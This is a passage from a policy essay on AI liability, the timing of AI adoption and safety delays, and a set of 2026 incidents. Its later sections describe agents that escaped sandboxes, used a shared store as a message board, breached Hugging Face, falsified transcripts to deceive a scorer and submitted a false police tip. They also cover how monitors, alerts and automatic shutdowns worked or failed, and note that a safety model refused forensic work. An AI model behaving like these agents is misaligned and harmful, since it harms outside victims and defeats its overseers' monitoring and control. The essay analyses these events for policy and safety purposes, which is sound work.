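| π | Award without the precaution | Award with the precaution | Company's expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| 20% | $500 billion | $250 billion | $50 billion |
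| 15% | $667 billion | $333 billion | $25 billion |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $500 billion | nothing |

As long as π is at least 20%, the company saves exactly what society gains, which is what Weil wants. Below 20%, the saving shrinks fast. The company would still buy the $10 billion precaution if π were slightly above 12%. At 10%, either award would take everything it owned, so damages for near misses would give it no reason to be more careful.

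Courts might not apply the correction for π at all. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets out a formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *C*ₜ is all the harm for which victims could be expected to recover damages. The last fraction compares how closely this kind of injury is related to catastrophe with the average for all injuries. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If the same precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.

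Because *C*ₜ is an expected harm, dividing by it can have the same effect as dividing by π. Suppose the only possible near miss would do $10 million of harm and has a 20% chance of happening and reaching judgment. *C*ₜ is then $2 million, and the punitive award is five times *N*. But Weil also suggests that juries could work out how much harm the system had actually done, since its owner would presumably withdraw it after the failure. That would make *C*ₜ $10 million and the award only *N*, so the company would expect to pay for only a fifth of the risk it had created.

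### What raises or lowers π

Four things must happen before a near miss leads to a full award. The system must fail in a small way before it fails in a large one, someone must notice the harm and trace it to the developer, a victim must take the case to judgment, and the court must agree to count the catastrophe that did not happen. If each step had a two-in-three chance, π would be just under 20%.

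Some kinds of AI system would make a near miss more likely. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan, Weil described a system whose only goal is to finish its clinical trial, even if it is caught afterwards, and another that scams people online to build up resources for a takeover until somebody shuts it down. Good records, a duty to report incidents, and a statute specifying how courts should calculate the award would each raise π further.

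Systems that hide their failures, confidential settlements, and injuries too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit would all lower π. Judges are another obstacle. Weil told Filan that courts had not followed the advice of Polinsky and Shavell, who were far more prestigious than he was, and that nobody should expect courts to follow his.

The lack of such judgments so far does not matter much. Weil points out that if companies expected near misses to be expensive, they might prevent them so well that no case ever came to court. For this to work, companies have to believe that π is high.

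Companies might also find ways to lower π without making a catastrophe any less likely. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article on rules that divide the harm by the chance of punishment, observes that better behavior usually lowers that chance, so the effect on deterrence depends on whether courts use each defendant's own probability or an average for everyone. Suppose courts assume that π is 50% and award $200 billion. A company trains its model to avoid small, embarrassing failures, which cuts its own π to 25% but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Its expected bill falls from $100 billion to $50 billion, as much as the real precaution would have saved it.

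Weil answers this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* by putting heavy weight on how closely each injury is related to catastrophe. This is a good answer if some injuries that reveal the risk of catastrophe still occur. But under his formula, a company that eliminated every injury victims could sue over would pay no punitive damages, whatever risk was left.

A regulator's fine can be far smaller, because it only has to make skipping the precaution unprofitable. The developer in the illustration saves at most $10 billion by skipping it, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of a little over $20 billion is enough. With $500 billion in assets, the company could pay a sufficient fine even if the chance of detection were only slightly above 2%, about a tenth of the π that full near-miss damages require. However, the regulator needs to know that the precaution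 exists and works.

### A model with extreme AI risk

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models products, such as self-driving vehicles, whose AI can cause both ordinary accidents and harm so large that full liability is impractical. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can stop them from giving their products too much autonomy. This can benefit society even if it discourages some research. When research reduces AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right level of both autonomy and research.

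Liability cannot achieve this when companies have to direct research specifically at the extreme risk. Chen and Hua add, in the version published in The Economic Journal in 2026, that regulations limiting the extreme risk can then perform better. This makes sense. A carmaker that pays extra for every crash will fund research that prevents crashes, and some of that research may also make a catastrophe less likely. But research that prevents only the catastrophe would not reduce what the carmaker pays for crashes.

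Chen and Hua show that regulation can do better. Their result supports combining a rule aimed at extreme risk with generous damages for ordinary accidents, since damages are still useful in their model. It does not establish how large the extreme risk from a frontier model is, or whether legislators would write a rule that reduced it.

### Would developers protect themselves anyway?

Weil argued that AI companies' own losses in a catastrophe would not give them enough incentive to prevent one. Filan had objected that a really serious disaster would be quite bad for the companies too, and Weil replied that it would be orders of magnitude less bad for them than for the world. He imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, and said the bet was good for the company and bad for everyone else.

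The arithmetic supports his claim. Filan mentioned that US regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion. That is more than the expected profit of $50 billion, even before counting future generations. But an executive who valued his own life at $10 million would count his own risk of death as a loss of $10.

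The gap is just as wide for a disaster short of extinction. A catastrophe that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm at the same value per life, but most executives would probably survive it.

The objection is much stronger when the risk is high. Few people would accept a 10% chance of death for any amount of money, so an executive who believed his company's next model carried that risk would have a strong reason to stop. Some who continue must think the danger is much smaller, or that a rival will build the same thing if they do not. Larger damages might not change either belief, and the people making the decisions might not bear them. Polinsky and Shavell point out that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault.

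### What the model leaves out

Each party in Shavell's model decides how careful to be without worrying about competitors. A frontier developer that spends $10 billion and six months on a precaution may lose customers to a competitor that does not. If that competitor then releases an equally dangerous system, the first developer may have given up its lead for very little safety. A rule that requires both to take the precaution removes the advantage of skipping it, at least within one country.

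Changing liability rules can address part of this problem. A proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would introduce "shared residual liability", which would give frontier companies a financial stake in one another's failures. Each would then have a reason to develop safety tools and share them with its rivals. In the illustration, five companies with $500 billion each would together have $2.5 trillion at stake. If courts survived the catastrophe, the precaution would save the five $12.5 billion in total, so they would gain by paying for it jointly even though none would buy it alone. Near-miss damages would also become affordable at a π of only 4%. Companies might resist a scheme that made them pay for a careless rival, but it would give them a strong reason to monitor one another.

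Mistaken beliefs are harder to correct. Suppose the developer in the illustration thinks the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% instead of 1%. Even if it could pay the full $10 trillion, it would expect the precaution to save only $500 million, so it would not take it. Shavell's extension helps only if the regulator estimates the risk more accurately than the developer does.

Weil admitted to AXRP that liability by itself would do little to influence someone like Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who did not believe in existential risk from AI. Weil relies on compulsory insurance to have someone more cautious assess the risk. But he also said that, as he understood it, insurance policies tended to stop at about $10 billion. An insurer with that much at stake would expect to save only $50 million from the precaution in the illustration. It might judge the risk more accurately than the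 developer, but it would have too little to lose to insist on a $10 billion precaution.

Regulators may also know much less than Shavell assumed. He assumed that a regulator cannot tell which company is most dangerous but knows how much each dollar spent on care reduces the chance of an accident. Nobody knows that for frontier AI, which is Weil's main reason for preferring liability.

This is a serious point, but a regulator does not need to be certain. If the $10 billion precaution has more than a one-in-five chance of halving the risk, and otherwise does no harm, society gains on average from requiring it. The required chance is this low because the hypothetical catastrophe is so large. If the risk were smaller, or the precaution might make things worse, the regulator would need to know much more.

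Courts make mistakes too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from useful activity. They think it may be worth gathering some information about companies' risks beforehand and basing safety standards on it. In some situations, they would exempt companies that met the standard from all liability. That would be reasonable for a well-understood technology, but a standard for frontier AI would still be largely guesswork, so van der Merwe and colleagues were right to be wary of such protection.

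As Weil conceded to Filan, neither liability nor ordinary safety rules would help much if a system looked safe to everyone but was not. Someone would have to learn more about such systems before anyone built one.

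## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

Nobody knows how much a given precaution would reduce the risk from frontier AI, so a government might do better to learn more before it acts. The problem with waiting is known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive.

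Both sides can use Collingridge's dilemma. Thierer can argue that we know too little about AI's effects to regulate it yet, and Bengio and colleagues can argue that AI will be too hard to change if we wait. Collingridge himself advised people to prefer decisions they could correct later. Regulating too early is easier to correct than waiting too long, because a legislature can postpone or repeal a bad law, but nobody could reverse a lasting loss of control.

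### What an open choice is worth

Two papers gave this idea a mathematical form in 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on whether to develop a natural area, and one by Claude Henry, who reached much the same result independently. They showed that when one choice is permanent and people expect to know more later, keeping the other choice open has an extra value, called option value, that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. For example, a town that waits a year before flooding a valley for a reservoir can still build the dam, and it can use what biologists learn about the valley in the meantime to decide whether it should.

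Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system would yield benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe and will do irreversible harm of 300. Deploying it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so a regulator who looked only at expected harms and benefits would approve it. If the regulator instead holds the system back for one period, tests will show for certain whether it is safe. There is a 95% chance that it is, in which case people get the second period's benefit of 10. Delay is therefore worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, almost twice as much as deploying now, even though it gives up the first period's benefit.

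Delaying is better only because the regulator learns something in the meantime. If the period passes without any tests, the risk is still 5%, and the one remaining period of benefit (10) is less than the expected harm (15). The regulator would then never deploy the system, so delay is worth 0 and deploying now is better.

Waiting is also the better choice only because the harm is permanent. Suppose people could stop the harm after one period, with a total loss of 30. A safe system would still yield 20, and an unsafe one would yield 10 − 30 = −20 before people withdrew it. Deploying now would be worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18, more than the 9.5 from waiting.

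If the tests never fail a safe system, they need to catch only about 69% of unsafe ones for delay to beat deploying now. But a lasting loss of control would be much worse than 300 on this scale, and greater possible harm calls for better evidence of safety. If the harm were 3,000, deploying now would be worth −130, and the regulator would hold the system back with or without tests. The tests would have to catch about 94% of unsafe systems to justify deploying one that passed.

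Option value therefore supports delaying the irreversible step. A government that postpones regulation while companies keep building more capable systems lets that step go ahead, which in the illustration means letting the developer deploy now.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists who have modelled AI disagree about how people would learn whether it is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster gives people more reason to think none is coming.

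In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, reaching every sector after about 40 years.

A technology that might prove harmful should spread more slowly if it improves faster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, raising its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year means full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology becomes more capable, so it would do more damage if it proved harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay matters less. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax early use, or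 keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looked safer.

These long delays depend heavily on slow learning. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% chance has fallen only to about 8%. The model also fits loss of control only loosely, because in it, damage stays within the sectors that have adopted the technology. A system that escaped from one laboratory could harm companies that had never used it. A year without a disaster is also less reassuring if the system may be hiding its aims.

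Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reached a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) by assuming that people discover harm only by using AI, and that wider use reveals it sooner. In another example with invented numbers, AI yields 10 per period, has a 40% chance of being harmful, and does damage of 30 per period if it is. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 2 on average but shows whether it is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is harmless and yields another 10 in the second period, so adopting it is worth −2 + 6 = 4 on average. A planner should therefore adopt it despite the expected loss at first, as long as people can stop using it if it proves harmful.

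The answer is less clear if they cannot stop. A planner who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should hold some of it back in case the news is bad. A planner who would have adopted none may want to try a little to find out whether the pessimism is justified. The table shows how the chance to learn changes early adoption in Gans's model.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
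|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when a product behaves much the same way in use as in the laboratory, as drugs do. They are less informative about how students will respond to a chatbot, or how a new algorithm will change behavior on social media. In a newspaper article the same year, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommended running small experiments while people could still limit the damage, instead of pausing.

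That is good advice for the harms he mainly discusses, such as lost jobs and misinformation, but poor advice for a system that could cause a lasting loss of control, because the loss itself might be the first clear sign of danger. People can learn from smaller failures beforehand, as Kapoor and Narayanan did from the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI was still testing those agents internally, so learning from them did not require wide adoption.

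Regulators can learn in both ways at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who knows less than the company and is unsure how much the company cares about harm to others. They recommend that the regulator cap how far the company can scale up its technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. A company with private reasons for concern can stay below the cap. Since the company cares less than society about the harm, anything that worries it enough to slow down should worry society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guarantee in the worst case.

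In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face a month later did little serious damage, so they might still say the same. But we cannot infer the right speed limit for stronger systems from a good record with weaker ones, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open what that limit should be.

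### How much risk growth could justify

How much we lose by waiting depends on what AI would bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth, leaving aside the possibility of learning more first. He starts from estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

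Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. If people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, running AI for another year brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and an expected loss worth 6% (1% × 6), so society should continue. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to what they consume. They should stop using AI when that value reaches ten times consumption.

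How soon this happens depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is 1%. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would face a one-in-three chance of extinction and, if they survived, would be 55 times richer. If the value of extra income falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not start in either case. Jones describes the 1% and 2% figures as completely made up, but the answer depends heavily on which is used. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when risk aversion is above 1, a planner should accept very little existential risk, however fast the growth.

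Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction from adopting AI. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, people should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth. Even infinite wealth raises the limit only to 7.1%, because money can improve a life only so much. But if AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%.

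Jones's limits compare adopting AI with never adopting it, so they don't imply that anyone should accept a 10% risk today. If a year of safety work could reduce the risk from 10% to 5%, adopting AI next year might be better than adopting it now or never. Jones acknowledges at the end of the paper that delay may be best until further work can no longer lower the risk.

### Costs of delay that nobody can recover

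Delay also does irreversible harm. Someone who dies next year will not benefit from a medicine that arrives the year after. Nick Bostrom, who helped make the original case for precaution, gives these deaths great weight in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If superintelligence extended people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life even if it carried a 96% chance of killing everyone immediately.

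This calculation, too, compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, it is often better to wait, usually for a few months to a few years. He favors developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the system itself. People who are old or very ill have reason to want a shorter wait than the young and healthy.

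Even if AI could prevent every death from the day of its launch, a delay would only need to reduce the risk slightly to be worthwhile. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. A one-year delay that cut the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point would therefore save more lives than were lost by waiting. Short delays look worse in Bostrom's model because it sets everyone's chance of dying each year at one in 40, about three times the actual average.

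Bostrom also counts only people who are alive today. He notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. Some people alive today also oppose hurrying. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The timing of Bostrom's pause is a more serious problem for those worried about loss of control. When the pause begins, the developer already has the dangerous system, so pausing helps only if the system stays contained and nobody steals it. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, and Christiano's warning about theft applies to this kind of pause.

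A developer that waits may also lose its lead to a less careful rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) argues that firms in a large enough market will race to build artificial general intelligence even though they should expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

The two-period illustration can include a rival that might deploy while the leader waits. If the rival's system were as risky as the leader's, society would get 5, the same as if the leader had deployed at once, though the leader would lose business. If the rival's system were twice as likely to be unsafe, its deployment would be worth 20 − 30 = −10, and waiting would be better than deploying now only if the chance of the rival stepping in were below about 23%. The 23% threshold applies only if the leader could keep the rival out of the market by deploying first. If the rival would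 deploy anyway, hurrying adds the leader's risk to the rival's.

Stopping all technological progress could also be dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that some risky technologies already exist, and progress can bring ways to reduce those risks or make people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the rate of progress that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good reason not to freeze technology in general, but a weaker reason to build one especially dangerous kind of AI, because work on vaccines, computer security and AI safety could continue without it.

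### Research that would make a delay worthwhile

The value of extra time depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the risk of catastrophe from each leading company at about 1% a month. The group also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan asks whether a company could stay under such a cap without falling more than a year behind schedule.

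In Gan's main scenario, without further safety research, the most capable system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times to meet the cap, which would take about 17 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. The company has 30 months in total, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If research were a little over half as productive, safety work would take all 30 months, leaving no time to build the system.

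In Gan's solution, the company does safety research first and then follows its original development schedule. Waiting makes that schedule easier to follow because the company's computing power quadruples every year. After a year, it can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits. In that case, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

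The 75% and the assumed pace of research are both judgments by the AI Futures Project, so measuring that pace would be one of the best uses of a delay. Researchers could train models with known hidden faults, ask independent teams to find them, and see how much the success rate improved over several months. This would also help estimate how many unsafe systems a test would catch, which determined whether waiting was worthwhile in the two-period illustration. Planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would probably be too optimistic.

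Crude tests can still help. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe also has a 20% chance of failing each test. A few such tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but a system that is almost certain to be disastrous will usually fail at least one. Developers who respond to the results do better than those who choose a launch date in advance. Bostrom stresses that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans. An if-then commitment could settle beforehand how they would respond to the results.

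Research on containing and shutting down a system that has already failed could be just as valuable. In the illustration, being able to stop the harm after one period raised the value of deploying now from 5 to 18. If a system might resist being stopped, researchers would need to show that the method worked before anyone had to depend on it.

A pause without research would do much less good. One option on the AI Futures Project's list is to halt work on more capable systems and use all of a company's computing power to serve customers. In Gan's model, this stops the danger from growing but produces no safety knowledge, and the systems already in use remain just as dangerous.

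Governments could pay for much of the necessary research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. In the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. The right amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, so it would make sense to spend some of the money first on finding that out.

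## Would an escaped system be noticed and stopped?

In the two-period illustration, being able to stop an unsafe AI system after one period more than tripled the value of deploying it. This result assumed that people would notice the harm and act on it at once. Events at OpenAI in 2026 are the best evidence so far of how long this takes in practice.

### Sixty-four days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how good its models were at hacking. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be cut off from the internet and from one another. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards used in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. An unreleased research model,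 which the company had trained to be unusually persistent, caused most of the trouble.

OpenAI's technical report dates the first attempt to get around the restrictions to 8 May, while OpenAI was still training its models. An agent that needed some files from the internet tried to reach them and failed. Over the next few weeks, agents began leaving one another notes in a shared internal software store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but nobody stopped the work.

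On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. The next day, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

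Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They already had the answers it required, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

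Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent but said it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network, where agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face again, and the two companies concluded they were probably investigating the same event.

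OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped training and using the main model. On 29 July, it found another copy from the same family still running and shut that down too.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First failed attempt to reach the internet, 8 May | Staff notice unauthorised activity, 26 May | 18 |
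| Staff notice unauthorised activity, 26 May | Intrusion begins, 10 July | 45 |
| Alert judged not to require a halt, 27 June | Intrusion begins, 10 July | 13 |
| Tests restart, 7 July | Intrusion begins, 10 July | 3 |
| Intrusion begins, 10 July | Alert that leads OpenAI to investigate, 19 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI links it to its own models, 20 July | 4 |
| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | Last active copy shut down, 29 July | 9 |
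| Staff notice unauthorised activity, 26 May | Last active copy shut down, 29 July | 64 |

For the first 45 of those 64 days, the main problem was that people who had seen warning signs did not act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had seen it again in June. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

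After 10 July, the problem was the attack's speed. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI's own alert sounded on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face was also replacing stolen credentials, but OpenAI did not deliberately end the attack.

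The copy that OpenAI found on 29 July was on the company's own computers and had not escaped. Finding every copy should be easiest there, but the search still took nine days.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules. The staff then switched to an openly available Chinese model. Safeguards that cannot distinguish an attacker from a victim may therefore slow the response to the next incident.

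The agents had enough access to do more harm than they did. Most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, and a Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it only simulated the result.

### A warning shot or an ordinary failure

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" and sees it as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, takes the same view in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* and expects more significant incidents.

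In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, four technology policy specialists (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argue that calling the agents rogue hides the decisions people made. With an accompanying Princeton report, they propose treating the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional safeguard failures for which a company can be held to account. They see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI set the goals, loosened some restrictions, decided on 27 June not to stop the test and restarted it ten days later. They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

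Part of their chronology makes the June decision look worse than it was, because it links the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June. METR counted them between 8 and 13 July, and the responders in June saw a smaller problem. But OpenAI confirms that the responders knew agents were using the software store to communicate and to get into other parts of the network, which was reason enough to stop a hacking test.

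If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the ordinary remedies suit this case well. A lawyer could name several precautions that OpenAI should have taken, with strong evidence that they were available. Weil had worried that plaintiffs would be unable to name even one in a case against a frontier developer. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning on many training runs, but had not switched it on for these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software from its public products. Several official investigations are now under way.

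If the incident is a warning shot that matters mainly because of what a stronger model might do next, compensating Hugging Face for its losses would address very little of the danger. Governments would need to regulate how developers contain and monitor models during internal use, or courts would need to award something like Weil's damages for near misses. IAPS points out that no federal law requires companies to report on internal models or incidents, and recommends better channels for sharing this information with the government.

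I would not choose between the two readings, because both fit the facts.

Nguyen and colleagues are right that the agents could be controlled in July. OpenAI's staff shut them down once they decided to, and the company's account mentions no resistance. But the models were running on OpenAI's own machines, which the company could switch off. An ordinary lapse in containment would be much harder to correct if the model had copied itself somewhere else. The failures were ordinary, but that is not very reassuring, because one of the richest and most expert AI companies had several in a row.

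### The other incidents of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem two weeks later and responded much faster than OpenAI. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including the attempt to get malicious code past a human maintainer that Christiano described in Toronto. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff had ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and was not monitoring the test as it ran.

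AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to the company's Claude Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs that tested it. The other was one of 35 runs that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and another member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concludes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

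Anthropic took months to find one case in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In July, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three such cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

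On 18 July, a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was generating practice tasks from randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

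Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, or got around a restriction to reach data. Some involved government websites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and the cases were much less serious than its earlier security incidents. They are still useful evidence about detection. When an action harms no one, as when a spam filter catches a false tip, no victim complains, and the developer may be the only one able to discover what happened.

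Pre-release tests can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not caught the failures, so it paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

### Faster ways to stop

These incidents led the companies to change how they monitor and stop their models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the company's first pause over safety concerns. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, although the incident had made them more urgent. It had also judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules.

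On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was still on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI says it has built more controls to keep its riskier work off the internet and is investing in using its own models to test them continuously. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or tests one that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

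An automatic shutdown could have helped in July, when the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. It would help most if it needed no human order, because staff who saw the alert on 27 June decided that a halt was unnecessary.

OpenAI says that after the most severe alerts, its responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule would have helped in June only if OpenAI had classed that alert as most severe, and a company under pressure to finish its tests might be tempted to class few alerts that way.

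Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated system that looks for signs that a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. When it finds them, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

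Automatic monitors depend on accurate records, and the July agents tried to tamper with theirs. METR found that the agents had learned how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications of this kind. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's findings, which METR published before seeing OpenAI's report. Both organisations agree that the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automatic scorer. An agent trying to deceive the security team would be a harder test of the same monitors.

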